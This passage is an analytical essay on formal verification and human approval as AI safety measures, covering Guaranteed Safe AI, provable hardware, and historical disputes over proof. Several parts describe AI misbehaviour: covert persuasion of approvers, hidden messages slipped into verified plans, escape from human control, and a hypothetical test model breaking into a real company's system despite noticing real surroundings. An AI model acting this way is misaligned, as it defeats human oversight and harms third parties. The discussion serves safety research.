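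*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) seems at first to point the other way. The experiment gave 3,160 Americans a custom-built chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject was relevant. This moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero, although a more sensitive measure found a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

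Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbot seldom attempted it. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to influence never saw the argument. More exposure did not clearly help, since a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. People also noticed some of the persuasion. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

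The small effect is reassuring for elections, but offers little reassurance to anyone who relies on human approval. An approver can't avoid the subject, because the job requires reading the case for the plan, so their situation is much closer to that of the people in the open conversation. The chatbot shifted those people's views even though they recognised that it was trying to persuade them, so warning an approver about the AI's motives may not be enough.

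Neither experiment shows that an AI could talk a trained reviewer into approving something dangerous. Hackenburg and colleagues name influence over human auditors as a risk, but their participants were paid survey-takers giving opinions on policy. A reviewer has a duty to be careful and can often look things up. Looking things up probably protects better than being careful, because people were poor at sensing which claims were false. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages might also help, but the slower AI matched coached debaters, who still moved opinion by nearly 10 points. A short explanation may also leave out something the reviewer needs.

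Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters less here than in politics, because a reviewer who has second thoughts months later cannot withdraw an approval that has already taken effect.

A proof can avoid relying on the approver's good judgement by covering every answer the approver might give. But if the system is safe whatever the approver answers, the approval adds nothing to its safety.

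### Errors that only a person noticed

Defenders of human approval can reply that people also catch errors that a formal system cannot represent. For example, a human reviewer saw that a theorem about gases, which Lean had accepted, was only vacuously true.

In February 2016, thieves used the credentials of Bangladesh's central bank on SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment orders, to request nearly $1 billion from the bank's account in New York. The orders were properly authenticated, and five of them, worth $101 million, went through. One sent $20 million towards a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, but the thieves had misspelled "foundation" as "fandation". Authentication does not check spelling, but Reuters reported that the mistake led Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment on, to ask Bangladesh for clarification, and the payment was stopped. The other $81 million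 reached the Philippines.

The person who noticed the mistake had advantages that Bybit's signers lacked. Deutsche Bank was outside the compromised system, could question the order through another channel, and still had time to stop the money. People also recognised the Bybit theft quickly, even though every transaction was valid under the blockchain's rules. NFTgators' *Bybit Suffers $1.46B Hack After ETH Cold Wallet is Compromised* credits an independent researcher known as ZachXBT with posting the news before the company confirmed it. But the ether had already gone, and *Communications of the ACM* later put the amount frozen or recovered at $40 million, less than 3 per cent of what the thieves took.

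## How do designs for provably safe AI deal with the physical world?

An approver who cannot judge an AI system's plan could ask for a proof that the plan is safe and have a simple program check it. Two influential proposals build on this idea. One calls for chips, drones and laboratory machines that would not operate without a proof. The other would check each output of an AI system against a mathematical model of the system's surroundings before the output takes effect. Both are meant to prevent harm outside the computer, so their proofs need premises about the physical world, and critics doubt that anyone can supply them.

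### Hardware that demands a proof

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in 1998. The supplier of a program includes a proof that it meets a stated specification, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. The supplier doesn't have to be honest, because a correct checker rejects any attempted proof of a false statement. Finding a proof can require an enormous search, but checking one is easy. A checker for the Metamath proof system has about 300 lines of code.

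Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI systems write the program and the proof but not the checker, so people would need to understand only the specification and the checker. They expect the finished programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to prove much about. A neural network would first learn a task, and AI tools would then turn what it learned into code that comes with a proof.

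None of this helps if somebody can run an unproved program on another computer. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want AI chips that run only proof-carrying code. They extend the idea to other devices through "provable contracts", in which secure hardware inside a drone, a robot or a DNA synthesiser checks a formal rule before the device acts. A provable contract should make a breach physically impossible, rather than relying on fear of the courts as an ordinary contract does. Other contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

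One of their examples is an AI chip that works only in permitted places, using a built-in GPS module to find its position. In the turnstile's notation, R is that nobody uses the chip anywhere else, S is that the chip runs only while the module reports a permitted position, and W includes the premise that the report is correct. False GPS signals, like those that led the yacht off course, would make that premise untrue even though every proof about the chip would still be valid.

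Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that the physical world poses open challenges for provably safe AI. One is to build "provably valid sensors", since an attacker might alter the video from a single camera. They suggest comparing several sensors. Another is to model tamper detection formally, ideally with a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack. They add that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any device, and that vandals can easily put a device out of action if it is designed to disable itself when attacked. A third challenge is to work out how far a real lock, motor or chip can depart from its mathematical description.

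In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro cited Intel's SGX as hardware that already offered some of the functions they needed. Two years later, researchers forged SGX reports. Tegmark and Omohundro had not relied on SGX as it stood, and wrote that guaranteed security would require hardware with precise proofs and a precise model of the adversary. But the security of their whole scheme depends on such hardware, which is still a research problem in their paper.

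They still argue that their approach is probably the only way to control an AI much more capable than people. Part of the argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation compatible with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it.

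Gödel's theorem is correct, but the situations compatible with the axioms may include some that cannot occur. If the axioms for the zoo turnstile leave out the height of the barrier, nobody can prove that visitors will not climb over it, even if it is four metres high. The lack of a proof means that either the barrier is climbable or the axioms are incomplete. The theorem supports their conclusion for a computer with a finite, fully described set of states, but no such description exists for a drone in a gust of wind.

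### A model, a specification and a verifier

A year later, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a broader family of designs. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
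- The **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The AI can remain a black box, because its outputs have no effect until the verifier has approved them. Since the safety specification is about effects in the world, it corresponds to R in the turnstile's notation, and the world model corresponds to W. For each proposed action a, the verifier tries to establish

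W, a ⊢ R

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels by how much safety each would give if it worked. The examples in the table are for an AI system that controls the heater of a chemical tank.

| Level | World model | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | The AI has learned from records of past heating |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network predicts the temperature |
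| 2 | A learned collection of causal models, which people test against known science | Software generates many possible heating laws, and people check that it gives the textbook law enough weight |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers have read and approved every equation |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics | A proof shows that the equations allow for everything the tank's contents could do |
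| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | The AI never sends a command above 80 per cent power, whatever the tank does |

Level 5 gives the firmest guarantee, but that guarantee covers the least about the tank, because whether 80 per cent power is safe depends on facts about the tank. A designer can also mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling sensors at level 5, a rigour they consider impossible for social phenomena. Taken literally, this would mean the system has to be safe whatever its sensors report. A car with no other source of information could hardly move if it had to meet this condition.

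Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this may be impossible for an AI that deals directly with the economy or an ecosystem, in which case machine learning would have to produce the model. A learned model might predict well and still be unsafe to rely on. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that an AI searching for the best plan can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

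For example, suppose that a model wrongly approves one plan in 1,000. A plan chosen at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of being one of these mistakes. But if an AI considers 5,000 independent plans, the chance that they include at least one mistake is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent

If the mistaken plans also look the most attractive, the AI will almost certainly choose one, even without any intention to deceive.

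### Wrong in a safe direction

A world model can support a guarantee without being exact, but it has to be a sound overapproximation, like the braking model that covered both dry and wet roads.

Suppose the tank starts at 20°C and has to stay below 50°C. The heater raises the temperature by between 1 and 2 degrees a minute, depending on how full the tank is. A simulator that predicts the average, 1.5 degrees a minute, would allow 18 minutes of heating because it predicts that the tank will reach 47°C, but a nearly empty tank would reach 56°C.

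Now suppose that the engineers do not know the exact range but are sure that the heater can never manage more than 3 degrees a minute. Their model allows any rise from 0 to 3 degrees. The verifier then approves heating for t minutes only if

20 + 3t < 50

so it approves anything under 10 minutes, and the real tank stays below 40°C. The model is less accurate than the simulator, but its errors are all on the side of caution. The price is that the verifier refuses a plan to heat the tank for 12 minutes, which would have taken it to 44°C at most.

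In simplified notation, let x be the complete state of the real tank, f(x) its state a minute later and a(x) the temperature in state x. Let g(T) be the set of temperatures that the model allows a minute after temperature T. The model is sound if, for every x,

a(f(x)) ∈ g(a(x))

which means that whatever the tank does next is among the things the model allows.

A model of the physical world can be useful without being sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, where the hardest part to model was the soft rubber's contact with the ball. The researchers represented this contact with three extra springs, and the model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But nobody has certified a limit on the error of those springs, so the robot's success does not show that the model is sound.

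The range of possible outcomes also widens with time. After an hour of heating, the tank model allows any temperature from 20 to 200°C and is almost useless. The AI can instead measure the temperature every few minutes and ask for approval again each time. Each guarantee is then easier to prove, but W now includes the premise that the thermometer is accurate to within a known error.

### People as sets of possible behaviours

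Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They point out that an accurate one would itself be an AI with general intelligence. They would therefore model each person as having a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and require the verifier to show that the AI's plan is safe whichever of those behaviours occur.

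This works for some physical movements. Suppose a household robot must be at rest before anyone touches it. It travels at 1 metre per second and can stop in half a second, during which it rolls 25 centimetres. If people approach at no more than 3 metres per second, someone could cover 1.5 metres while the robot stops. The robot therefore has to start braking when a person is 1.75 metres away, and nobody has to predict where that person will go.

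But a child might run faster than 3 metres per second. If the set includes a sprinter at 10 metres per second, the robot has to brake at 5.25 metres and can hardly ever move while somebody is in the room. The designers have to either accept a robot that is often useless or assume that people indoors do not sprint.

Choosing the set of behaviours is much harder when the AI system communicates in language. It may send someone a harmless recipe, and the reader may misread it, pass it to somebody with an allergy or start a kitchen fire. If the set includes every possible reaction, no message is provably safe. Using a smaller set means assuming a lot about how people respond to what they read, and those assumptions are especially doubtful for an AI that can persuade.

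Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, largely accepts this limit in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, and she thinks it is less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular people do, unless their differences average out over a large group. So it is more reasonable to model a city's electricity demand as a range than to model what one engineer will do after reading an AI's advice.

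### Does a guarantee need every detail?

Andrew Dickson objects that proofs can concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers formally verified properties of the software, but they had no proof that it would land or that a transistor would not fail. Dickson also argues that a proof about the physical world would need detailed and complete measurements of its starting state.

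Ammann replies that complete measurements are necessary for an exact prediction but not for a bound. In the tank example, the engineers can start from "between 18 and 22°C" and simply approve slightly shorter heating. Omohundro made a related point in the online discussion of Dickson's essay, using a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m and speed v, the spring has stiffness k and x is the distance from the resting position, then the energy

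E = ½mv² + ½kx²

stays constant. The weight can therefore never be farther from its resting position than √(2E/k). With k = 50 newtons per metre and E = 1 joule, the limit is 20 centimetres, and it holds for as long as nobody pushes the weight. Friction only makes it safer. No one has to simulate the motion or know where the weight started, as long as they know a limit on its energy.

After Omohundro (2024), in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, asked a mailing list which topics needed explaining, Jobst Heitzig raised a more general doubt. He wrote that all models are wrong to some extent, so it is unclear what the apparent guarantee guarantees. The tank example partly answers this, because its figure of 3 degrees a minute is wrong but harmless, as the true rate is lower. Heitzig suggested reasoning from the worst case instead of from probabilities, at least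 for human behaviour and unique events.

Planning for the worst case helps only if the modellers know which quantity to bound. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity depends on what is in human cells. Scientists have to learn this from observation, and Dalrymple and colleagues call for caution where the data leave uncertainty.

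Penicillin shows why that is difficult. Most people can take it safely, but it can kill somebody with a severe allergy. A model that allowed for every human body would rule out the drug, so a useful model needs the premise that the patient isn't allergic. Doctors could not have written that premise before they knew of the allergy, and widening the ranges for blood pressure and body weight would not have helped. Ammann's reply to Dickson is therefore convincing for tanks and springs, where engineers know which variables matter, but much less so for biology.

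Dickson also reads the proposals as promising a failure rate of zero. That is a fair reading of Tegmark and Omohundro, who write that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what is provably impossible". Dalrymple and colleagues promise less, accepting a bound on the probability of harm. For example, the verifier might establish that a component has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 15°C. That figure is only as good as the model it comes from. Dalrymple and colleagues would adjust it for a known chance of model error, but somebody would first have to estimate that chance.

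### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, describes the three-part design in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because the designers still have to convince people that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time listing what could go wrong and why.

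Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and regulators can challenge assumptions they can read. But Hatfield-Dodds's list of threats would also be explicit, so explicitness alone does not justify the extra work of building a full mathematical model.

Replacing a question with a related one can be worthwhile if the new question is easier to answer. Jackson and Zave's turnstile counts pushes on the barrier because it cannot detect entries. Engineers can similarly replace "will this heating plan damage the tank?" with "can the heater ever exceed 3 degrees a minute?", which they can investigate with a thermometer. Nobody has found a comparable substitute for "will this advice harm anyone?"

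Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate models must be possible wherever AI is most dangerous. They reason that an AI could carry out a complicated plan to escape human control only if it could predict the world reliably, which would mean that a good enough world model can exist. This seems too quick, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a verifier's model has to be right about every plan it approves. The AI's own knowledge might also be in a form that no human could audit.

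Hatfield-Dodds also objects to proving things about neural networks themselves. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and a proof that treats its rounded arithmetic as exact may not apply to the running program. Dalrymple and colleagues can avoid this problem because their verifier may check the network's output instead of the network, and Tegmark and Omohundro avoid it by replacing the network with ordinary code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that the strength of neural networks lies in how they learn, so once a network has found a good method, ordinary code could carry it out just as well. Someone would first have to extract that method from the network.

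Hatfield-Dodds calls verification an important part of a portfolio but objects to exaggerated claims for it. Ammann also recommends a portfolio and says that her approach is not a general solution to AI risk, so they still disagree mostly about how much money and effort it deserves.

### What could a DNA synthesiser guarantee?

The sharpest argument has been over machines that make DNA to order, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that such machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds replied that proving DNA safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson thought predicting how harmful a virus would be would require simulating an entire human body.

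Ammann responds with an overapproximation, arguing that scientists can show a virus cannot infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. They would have to model only how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the cell's surface, in a tiny patch of membrane. She acknowledges that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and that her wider plan for biological defence is beyond present capabilities.

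Other versions of the guarantee are more limited. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In the online discussion, Omohundro suggested a machine that makes only sequences a governing body has signed as safe.

| What the machine guarantees | What W has to contain |
|---|---|
| It makes nothing that harms people | A complete account of how DNA can affect the human body |
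| It makes no virus that can enter human cells | A complete list of the proteins on those cells, and a reliable model of how viral proteins act on them |
| It makes none of the pathogens on a list | Everything dangerous is on the list |
| It makes only what an authority has signed | The authority judges correctly, and nobody has copied its key |

The guarantees lower in the table are easier to prove because they depend on fewer claims about biology. A machine can already check a signature, but the signature doesn't establish that the DNA is safe, only that someone in authority thought so. Requiring one may still be a large improvement over selling synthesisers with no controls. Every guarantee in the table also depends on nobody having tampered with the machine.

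Even if all the biology is right, the proof applies only if the machine on the bench is the one it describes. Dickson asks how a buyer would know this, and how they would rule out a hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann suggests tying the proof to the machine with cryptographic authentication, perhaps through hardware such as FlexHEG, and agrees that people would also have to trust that the hardware had not been altered. Her answer therefore depends on technology that Ansari said still needs research.

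### Harm to systems that nobody has listed

Another participant in the online discussion asked how a specification could cover harm to other people's computers. Programmers can already prove that a program never writes past the end of its memory or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. Both are properties of the program and the devices it controls. But a program that sends only ordinary, permitted requests might still trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's database server.

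To rule this out, a proof would have to establish that

for every system the program can reach, the program's messages cause it no harm

W would then have to describe all those systems, including bugs their owners do not know about. The commenter expected the biological version to be much harder, because people can at least reproduce software's behavior exactly.

A designer can solve the problem by forbidding all contact with the outside, but then the program does nothing useful. A more practical specification lists the permitted actions instead of the forbidden harms. For example, a program may send one kind of request to three named servers and nothing else. Ammann favours this general approach, in which designers specify the permitted states for a particular setting rather than trying to define harm in general. A verifier can prove that the program stays within the list, but designers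 must still assume that everything on the list is harmless. This is a much smaller assumption, and the owners of the three servers can test it.

Omohundro would also secure the servers, and he told his critics that his main aim was to make infrastructure safe against AI attacks. If a server provably handles every possible request safely, nobody has to predict what an AI will send it. Where possible, it seems better to give responsibility for safety to the server's owner, who can describe the server, than to the AI system's author, who cannot describe the whole internet. Securing servers this way would mean replacing a great deal of existing software, which Omohundro expects society to do only after a large disaster.

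Omohundro also answered the claim that nobody can prove anything useful about the physical world. He pointed out that engineers have precise rules for bridges and that many bridges have lasted for centuries. A program could check each new design against the rules and issue a proof that it complies. A critic replied that the rules work because bridge designers want their bridges to stand. Somebody who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and look for cases the rules don't cover. Omohundro agreed that existing practice would not withstand powerful adversaries and that designers would also have to model possible attacks. A proof of compliance is therefore good evidence that a well-meaning engineer's bridge is safe, but weaker evidence when the designer is an AI whose motives nobody knows.

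An approved plan might also contain something the specification does not mention, such as a hidden message. This would be another analog hole, because the AI's answer has to leave the verified system to be useful. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that only one plan meets the specification. The AI can then either give that plan or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 plans were acceptable, its choice among them could convey ten bits. Few practical problems have a single acceptable answer, so she would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

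### Where a cautious model is still useful

A model in which anything can happen is always sound, but under it every action could have a bad outcome, so the verifier approves none. A useful guarantee requires a model that rules out enough to let the AI act while still including everything that really happens.

Air traffic meets both conditions fairly well. Aircraft obey well-understood laws of motion, so the acceleration limit in the wider ACAS X model is realistic, and they usually have enough room to avoid a collision. Ammann names electrical grids and supply chains as other good candidates because they are scientifically understood and not dominated by chaotic behaviour.

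Conditions also change after a model has been written. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, imagines a delivery robot that has trained in a warehouse's main corridor. Its learned model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but forklifts use the shortcut and none appeared during training. Delgrange would have the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has collected more data. The robot would stay in the corridor at first and gain freedom as its model improved.

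This is a sensible compromise, though Delgrange presents it as a research agenda, not a working system. Existing methods for constructing a provably correct controller need an explicit, finite model, and exploring all its states takes too much computation in large environments. Collecting data cannot remove every doubt either, since the shortcut may still be dangerous on the 101st trip even if no forklift appears in the first 100.

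Ammann says the approach is not for AI systems that can discover and exploit new physical principles. Such systems could act in ways that no existing model describes, so a model based on known physics would no longer be an overapproximation.

### What cheaper proofs change

When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their paper in 2023, an obvious objection was that proofs took too much labour. They correctly expected AI to remove this obstacle. Ammann noted that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal theorem proving, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in one year, and by 2026 an AI agent was writing the long proofs in the OSS-Verify project.

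Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but he thought the greatest difficulties came earlier, in writing the model and the specification. Ammann expects AI to help there too, by suggesting parts of a model and looking for surprising cases where the model is wrong, while people audit the result. This could make modelling much faster. But if an AI proposes a limit of 3 degrees a minute for the heater, that limit is only a premise, and somebody still has to find out whether the heater stays within it.

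Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, changed course for a similar reason. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, launched it under David Dalrymple to develop this approach. The original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate real economic benefits from frontier AI in business and safety-critical settings, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis.

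ARIA had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning abilities the programme needed, but it stopped the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained that it now expected many of these abilities to arrive soon without its help, judging by the trend across the last four or five leading models. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency put more effort into the programme's software tools instead, and Dalrymple no longer leads the programme. Ammann is now programme director.

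The programme has since moved towards applications, and is likely to start with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. These are sensible places to start because a program's surroundings are easier to describe than a power station's. Success would show that AI can verify products people use, but it would not show whether anyone can write a sound world model for an electrical grid or a hospital.

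Even a program's environment can differ from its description. Suppose testers tell an AI model that it is in a simulation and ask it to break into a practice network. But a configuration mistake has left the model connected to the internet, and it breaks into a real company's system.

A safety proof for this test would probably have relied on the premise that the model could not reach any real system. Even if the proof had been flawless, the model would still have entered one. Avoiding the error would take no advance in physics or biology, because the error is in the test's settings. The testers could not count on the model to reveal the mistake, because it might notice signs that its surroundings were real and carry on with its task anyway. A separate check for an internet connection before the test would probably reveal the mistake.

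## Can a guarantee be extended across the boundary?

Checking for an internet connection before a test gives evidence about whether the system is offline, but it doesn't prove the premise that the system will be offline during the test, since somebody could plug in a cable a minute later. In the 1980s, computer scientists and philosophers argued, often angrily, about whether a proof could ever establish a premise like this.

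### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York at the time. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, a possibility the designers had not foreseen.

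Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) argues that proving the station's program correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Every program works with a simplified model of the world, and its designers write the specification in terms of the same model. A proof of correctness shows that the program and the specification agree. If the model omits the moon, so do both of them, and the proof still succeeds. Simulation does not help either, because it tests the program against the same model. Smith wanted his colleagues to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

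He also gave a small example of how little this consistency can mean. Suppose the specification asks for two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given C = 14, a program may answer 1 and 14, which meets the specification even though the person who wrote it wanted 2 and 7. That mistake is easy to correct once somebody sees the output, but nobody noticed the problem with the moon until it rose.

Smith thought such surprises were inevitable because a model has to leave things out to be usable, while a computer that fires a missile or injects a drug also acts on what the model leaves out. This observation about models is right, but it does not show that every guarantee must fail. A very incomplete model can still be sound, as the model of the chemical tank was, but engineers cannot establish that it is sound by studying the model.

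Smith called proofs very useful, mainly because trying to write one forces programmers to spell out their model. But he considered them at best a supplement to experience with the system in real use. He hoped there would never be any such experience with the space-based missile defence that the United States was then planning.

### Fetzer and his critics

Three years later the philosopher James Fetzer put the objection more sharply. *Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1988) distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause a physical machine to do things. Mathematicians can prove that a method of sorting a list always works, but only experience can show what a particular computer will do when it runs the program. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

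In a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had promised one. Hoare had written that all the consequences of executing a program could in principle be found from its text by purely deductive reasoning.

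The logician Jon Barwise used the same quotation when he tried to settle the dispute. The mathematician Richard Dudley then pointed out that the quotation left out a phrase. Hoare had written "the consequences of executing it in any given environment". With the missing words restored, Hoare's sentence is close to Jackson and Zave's scheme, in which the requirement follows once the environment is given. Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the machine's real surroundings or a mathematical description of them, and deduction works only from the description.

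Other critics had better arguments than the ten. W. R. Bevier and two colleagues thought the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart was too small to matter. They said that denying any useful link between the two would mean denying that physical science is possible. John Dobson and Brian Randell thought that advocates of verification had oversold it, but that Fetzer had misunderstood what a proof was for. In their view, a proof gives evidence that certain kinds of error are absent, while the claim that a program will run correctly can only be refuted.

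In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise treated verification as ordinary applied mathematics. Astronomers cannot prove that their equations describe the planets, yet they predict eclipses. He used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for mistaking a mathematical model for the thing it describes. He pointed out that models of computers are unusually good because people design computers to behave like them. He was much less hopeful about modelling a program's surroundings and users, and wrote that modelling the solar system was "a piece of cake" by comparison.

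Two claims were confused in this dispute. The first, which is sound, is that deduction alone cannot prove a premise about the world. Logic cannot rule out that the moon reflects radar or that a damper wears out, because neither is a contradiction. Engineers can deduce one premise from others, such as a barrier's strength from the strength of its steel, but then someone has to test the steel.

The other claim is that verification is therefore of little use. Fetzer denied holding it. In a response published with the letter, he said only that nobody should pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee performance, and in a later online exchange he insisted he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. But Barwise reports that Fetzer also accepted a summary of his views that said there was little to gain, and much to lose, from trying to guarantee reliability.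 The claim does not follow, because the same reasoning would make it pointless to calculate the load on a bridge. Later searches for bugs in verified software also count against it, since they found bugs mostly outside the proved parts.

After the anger faded, the two sides were close to agreeing on the logic. Nancy Leveson, who had signed the letter, later wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". Smith had said much the same in 1985, and egdaylight quotes Leveson's sentence alongside Smith's paper.

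### A chip sold as proved

Companies were using the word "proof" in advertisements while philosophers were arguing about it. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, developed the VIPER microprocessor for uses such as civil aircraft and nuclear power stations. Promotional material claimed that VIPER was the first microprocessor on the market to offer both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

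Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge had done the main proofs, and she objected to the advertising. VIPER's designers had described the chip at several levels, from the effect of each instruction down to the logic gates. What connected one level to the next varied a great deal:

| Link | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Instructions to major steps | A machine-checked proof with over a million elementary inferences, which did not depend on how the chip does arithmetic |
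| Instructions to functional blocks | A proof of what the blocks do for each instruction, but none that this matches the specification |
| Functional blocks to logic gates | Simulation with selected test patterns |
| Logic gates to the physical chip | Tests of finished chips |

The first proof turned up several errors in the description of the processor. In one, the processor checked whether the previous instruction was legal, instead of the new one. The real chips did not have this fault, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. This weakens the guarantee, because if errors in the verified description do not carry over to the chip, there is little reason to think that the properties proved about it do.

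VIPER's top-level specification also left out operator resets and memory that fails to respond. The chip was meant to stop safely if the memory didn't respond, so the proofs did not cover one of the features that made it attractive for dangerous work.

Cohn argued in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that a claim that designers had proved the gate-level design correct could be called false, because nobody had finished such a proof. The claim about "the chip" was wrong for a more fundamental reason: proof applies only to formal descriptions of a physical object or of what its designers had in mind, and nobody can prove that those descriptions are accurate.

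NASA commissioned an outside review, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, in which Brock and Hunt (1991) concluded that the claims of formal verification were "unfounded" until somebody completed the missing steps. In a foreword, VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, conceded Fetzer's point that nobody could strictly claim a proof of a physical device. His team had therefore put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into making the design correct. One version of the chip ran in pairs that stopped if their results differed. To guard against faults in the design tools, the laboratory was paying for a second gate-level design produced using a different method.

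Charter Technologies, a small company that had sold VIPER products, sued the Ministry of Defence over the ministry's claims about the proof. The suit ended in 1991 without a ruling, so no court decided what "proof" meant. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, thought the affair involved a fundamental disagreement about the word's meaning.

Engineers have since dealt with Cohn's first objection. The University of Oxford reports that the formal verification of a newer processor, CHERIoT-Ibex, started as an undergraduate project. Her second objection still applies to every processor, including this one. At most, anyone trying to address it can make a guarantee depend on fewer premises, or on premises that are easier to check.

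### Keys made of light

Quantum key distribution (QKD) is the best example of this kind of repair. It allows Alice and Bob to create a shared secret key over an optical fibre that Carol may be tapping. Most key exchange on the internet relies on a conjecture that some mathematical problem is hard. QKD relies on physics instead, because Carol cannot in general measure a photon, a single particle of light, without disturbing it. The original scheme, which Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984, works like this:

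1. Alice sends Bob photons, each carrying a random bit. She encodes each bit in one of two ways, also chosen at random.
2. Bob measures each photon in one of the two ways, without knowing which one Alice used. If he chooses wrongly, his result is random.
3. They announce their choices publicly, but not the bits, and keep only the photons for which the choices matched.
4. They compare a sample of the remaining bits to see how many differ.
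5. If few enough differ, they correct the errors and compress the remaining bits into a shorter key, about which Carol knows almost nothing.

If Carol measures every photon and sends Bob a replacement, about 25 per cent of the compared bits will differ. She picks the wrong measurement half the time, and in those cases half of Bob's results are wrong.

The security proof has to cover much cleverer strategies. In 2000 Peter Shor and John Preskill showed that if a fraction e of the bits differ, Alice and Bob can turn at least a fraction

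1 − 2h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

of the remaining bits into a secret key. With 2 per cent errors that is about 72 per cent of them. At 11 per cent it falls to zero, and they have to give up. The result holds however powerful Carol's computers are, apart from a tiny chance of failure that Alice and Bob can set in advance. It does not promise them a key, since Carol can always cut the fibre.

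W for this guarantee includes the assumptions that the laws of quantum mechanics hold, Alice and Bob can verify that they are talking to each other, their choices are truly random, and their laboratories do not leak information. It also includes the assumption that the light sources and detectors behave as the proof describes.

In 2010 Lars Lydersen, Vadim Makarov and colleagues showed that Shor and Preskill's theorem, though still valid, did not apply to two commercial systems, made by ID Quantique and MagiQ Technologies, because its premise about detectors was false for them. By sending bright light through the fibre, Carol could stop the detectors from responding to single photons and control what they registered. She could then learn the entire key without causing the errors that Alice and Bob look for. A year later, researchers demonstrated a complete eavesdropper on a 290-metre link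 in Singapore.

ID Quantique tried to patch the detectors, but in 2016 Anqi Huang and colleagues tested its countermeasure and found that it also relied on an unrealistic assumption.

### Removing trust in the detectors

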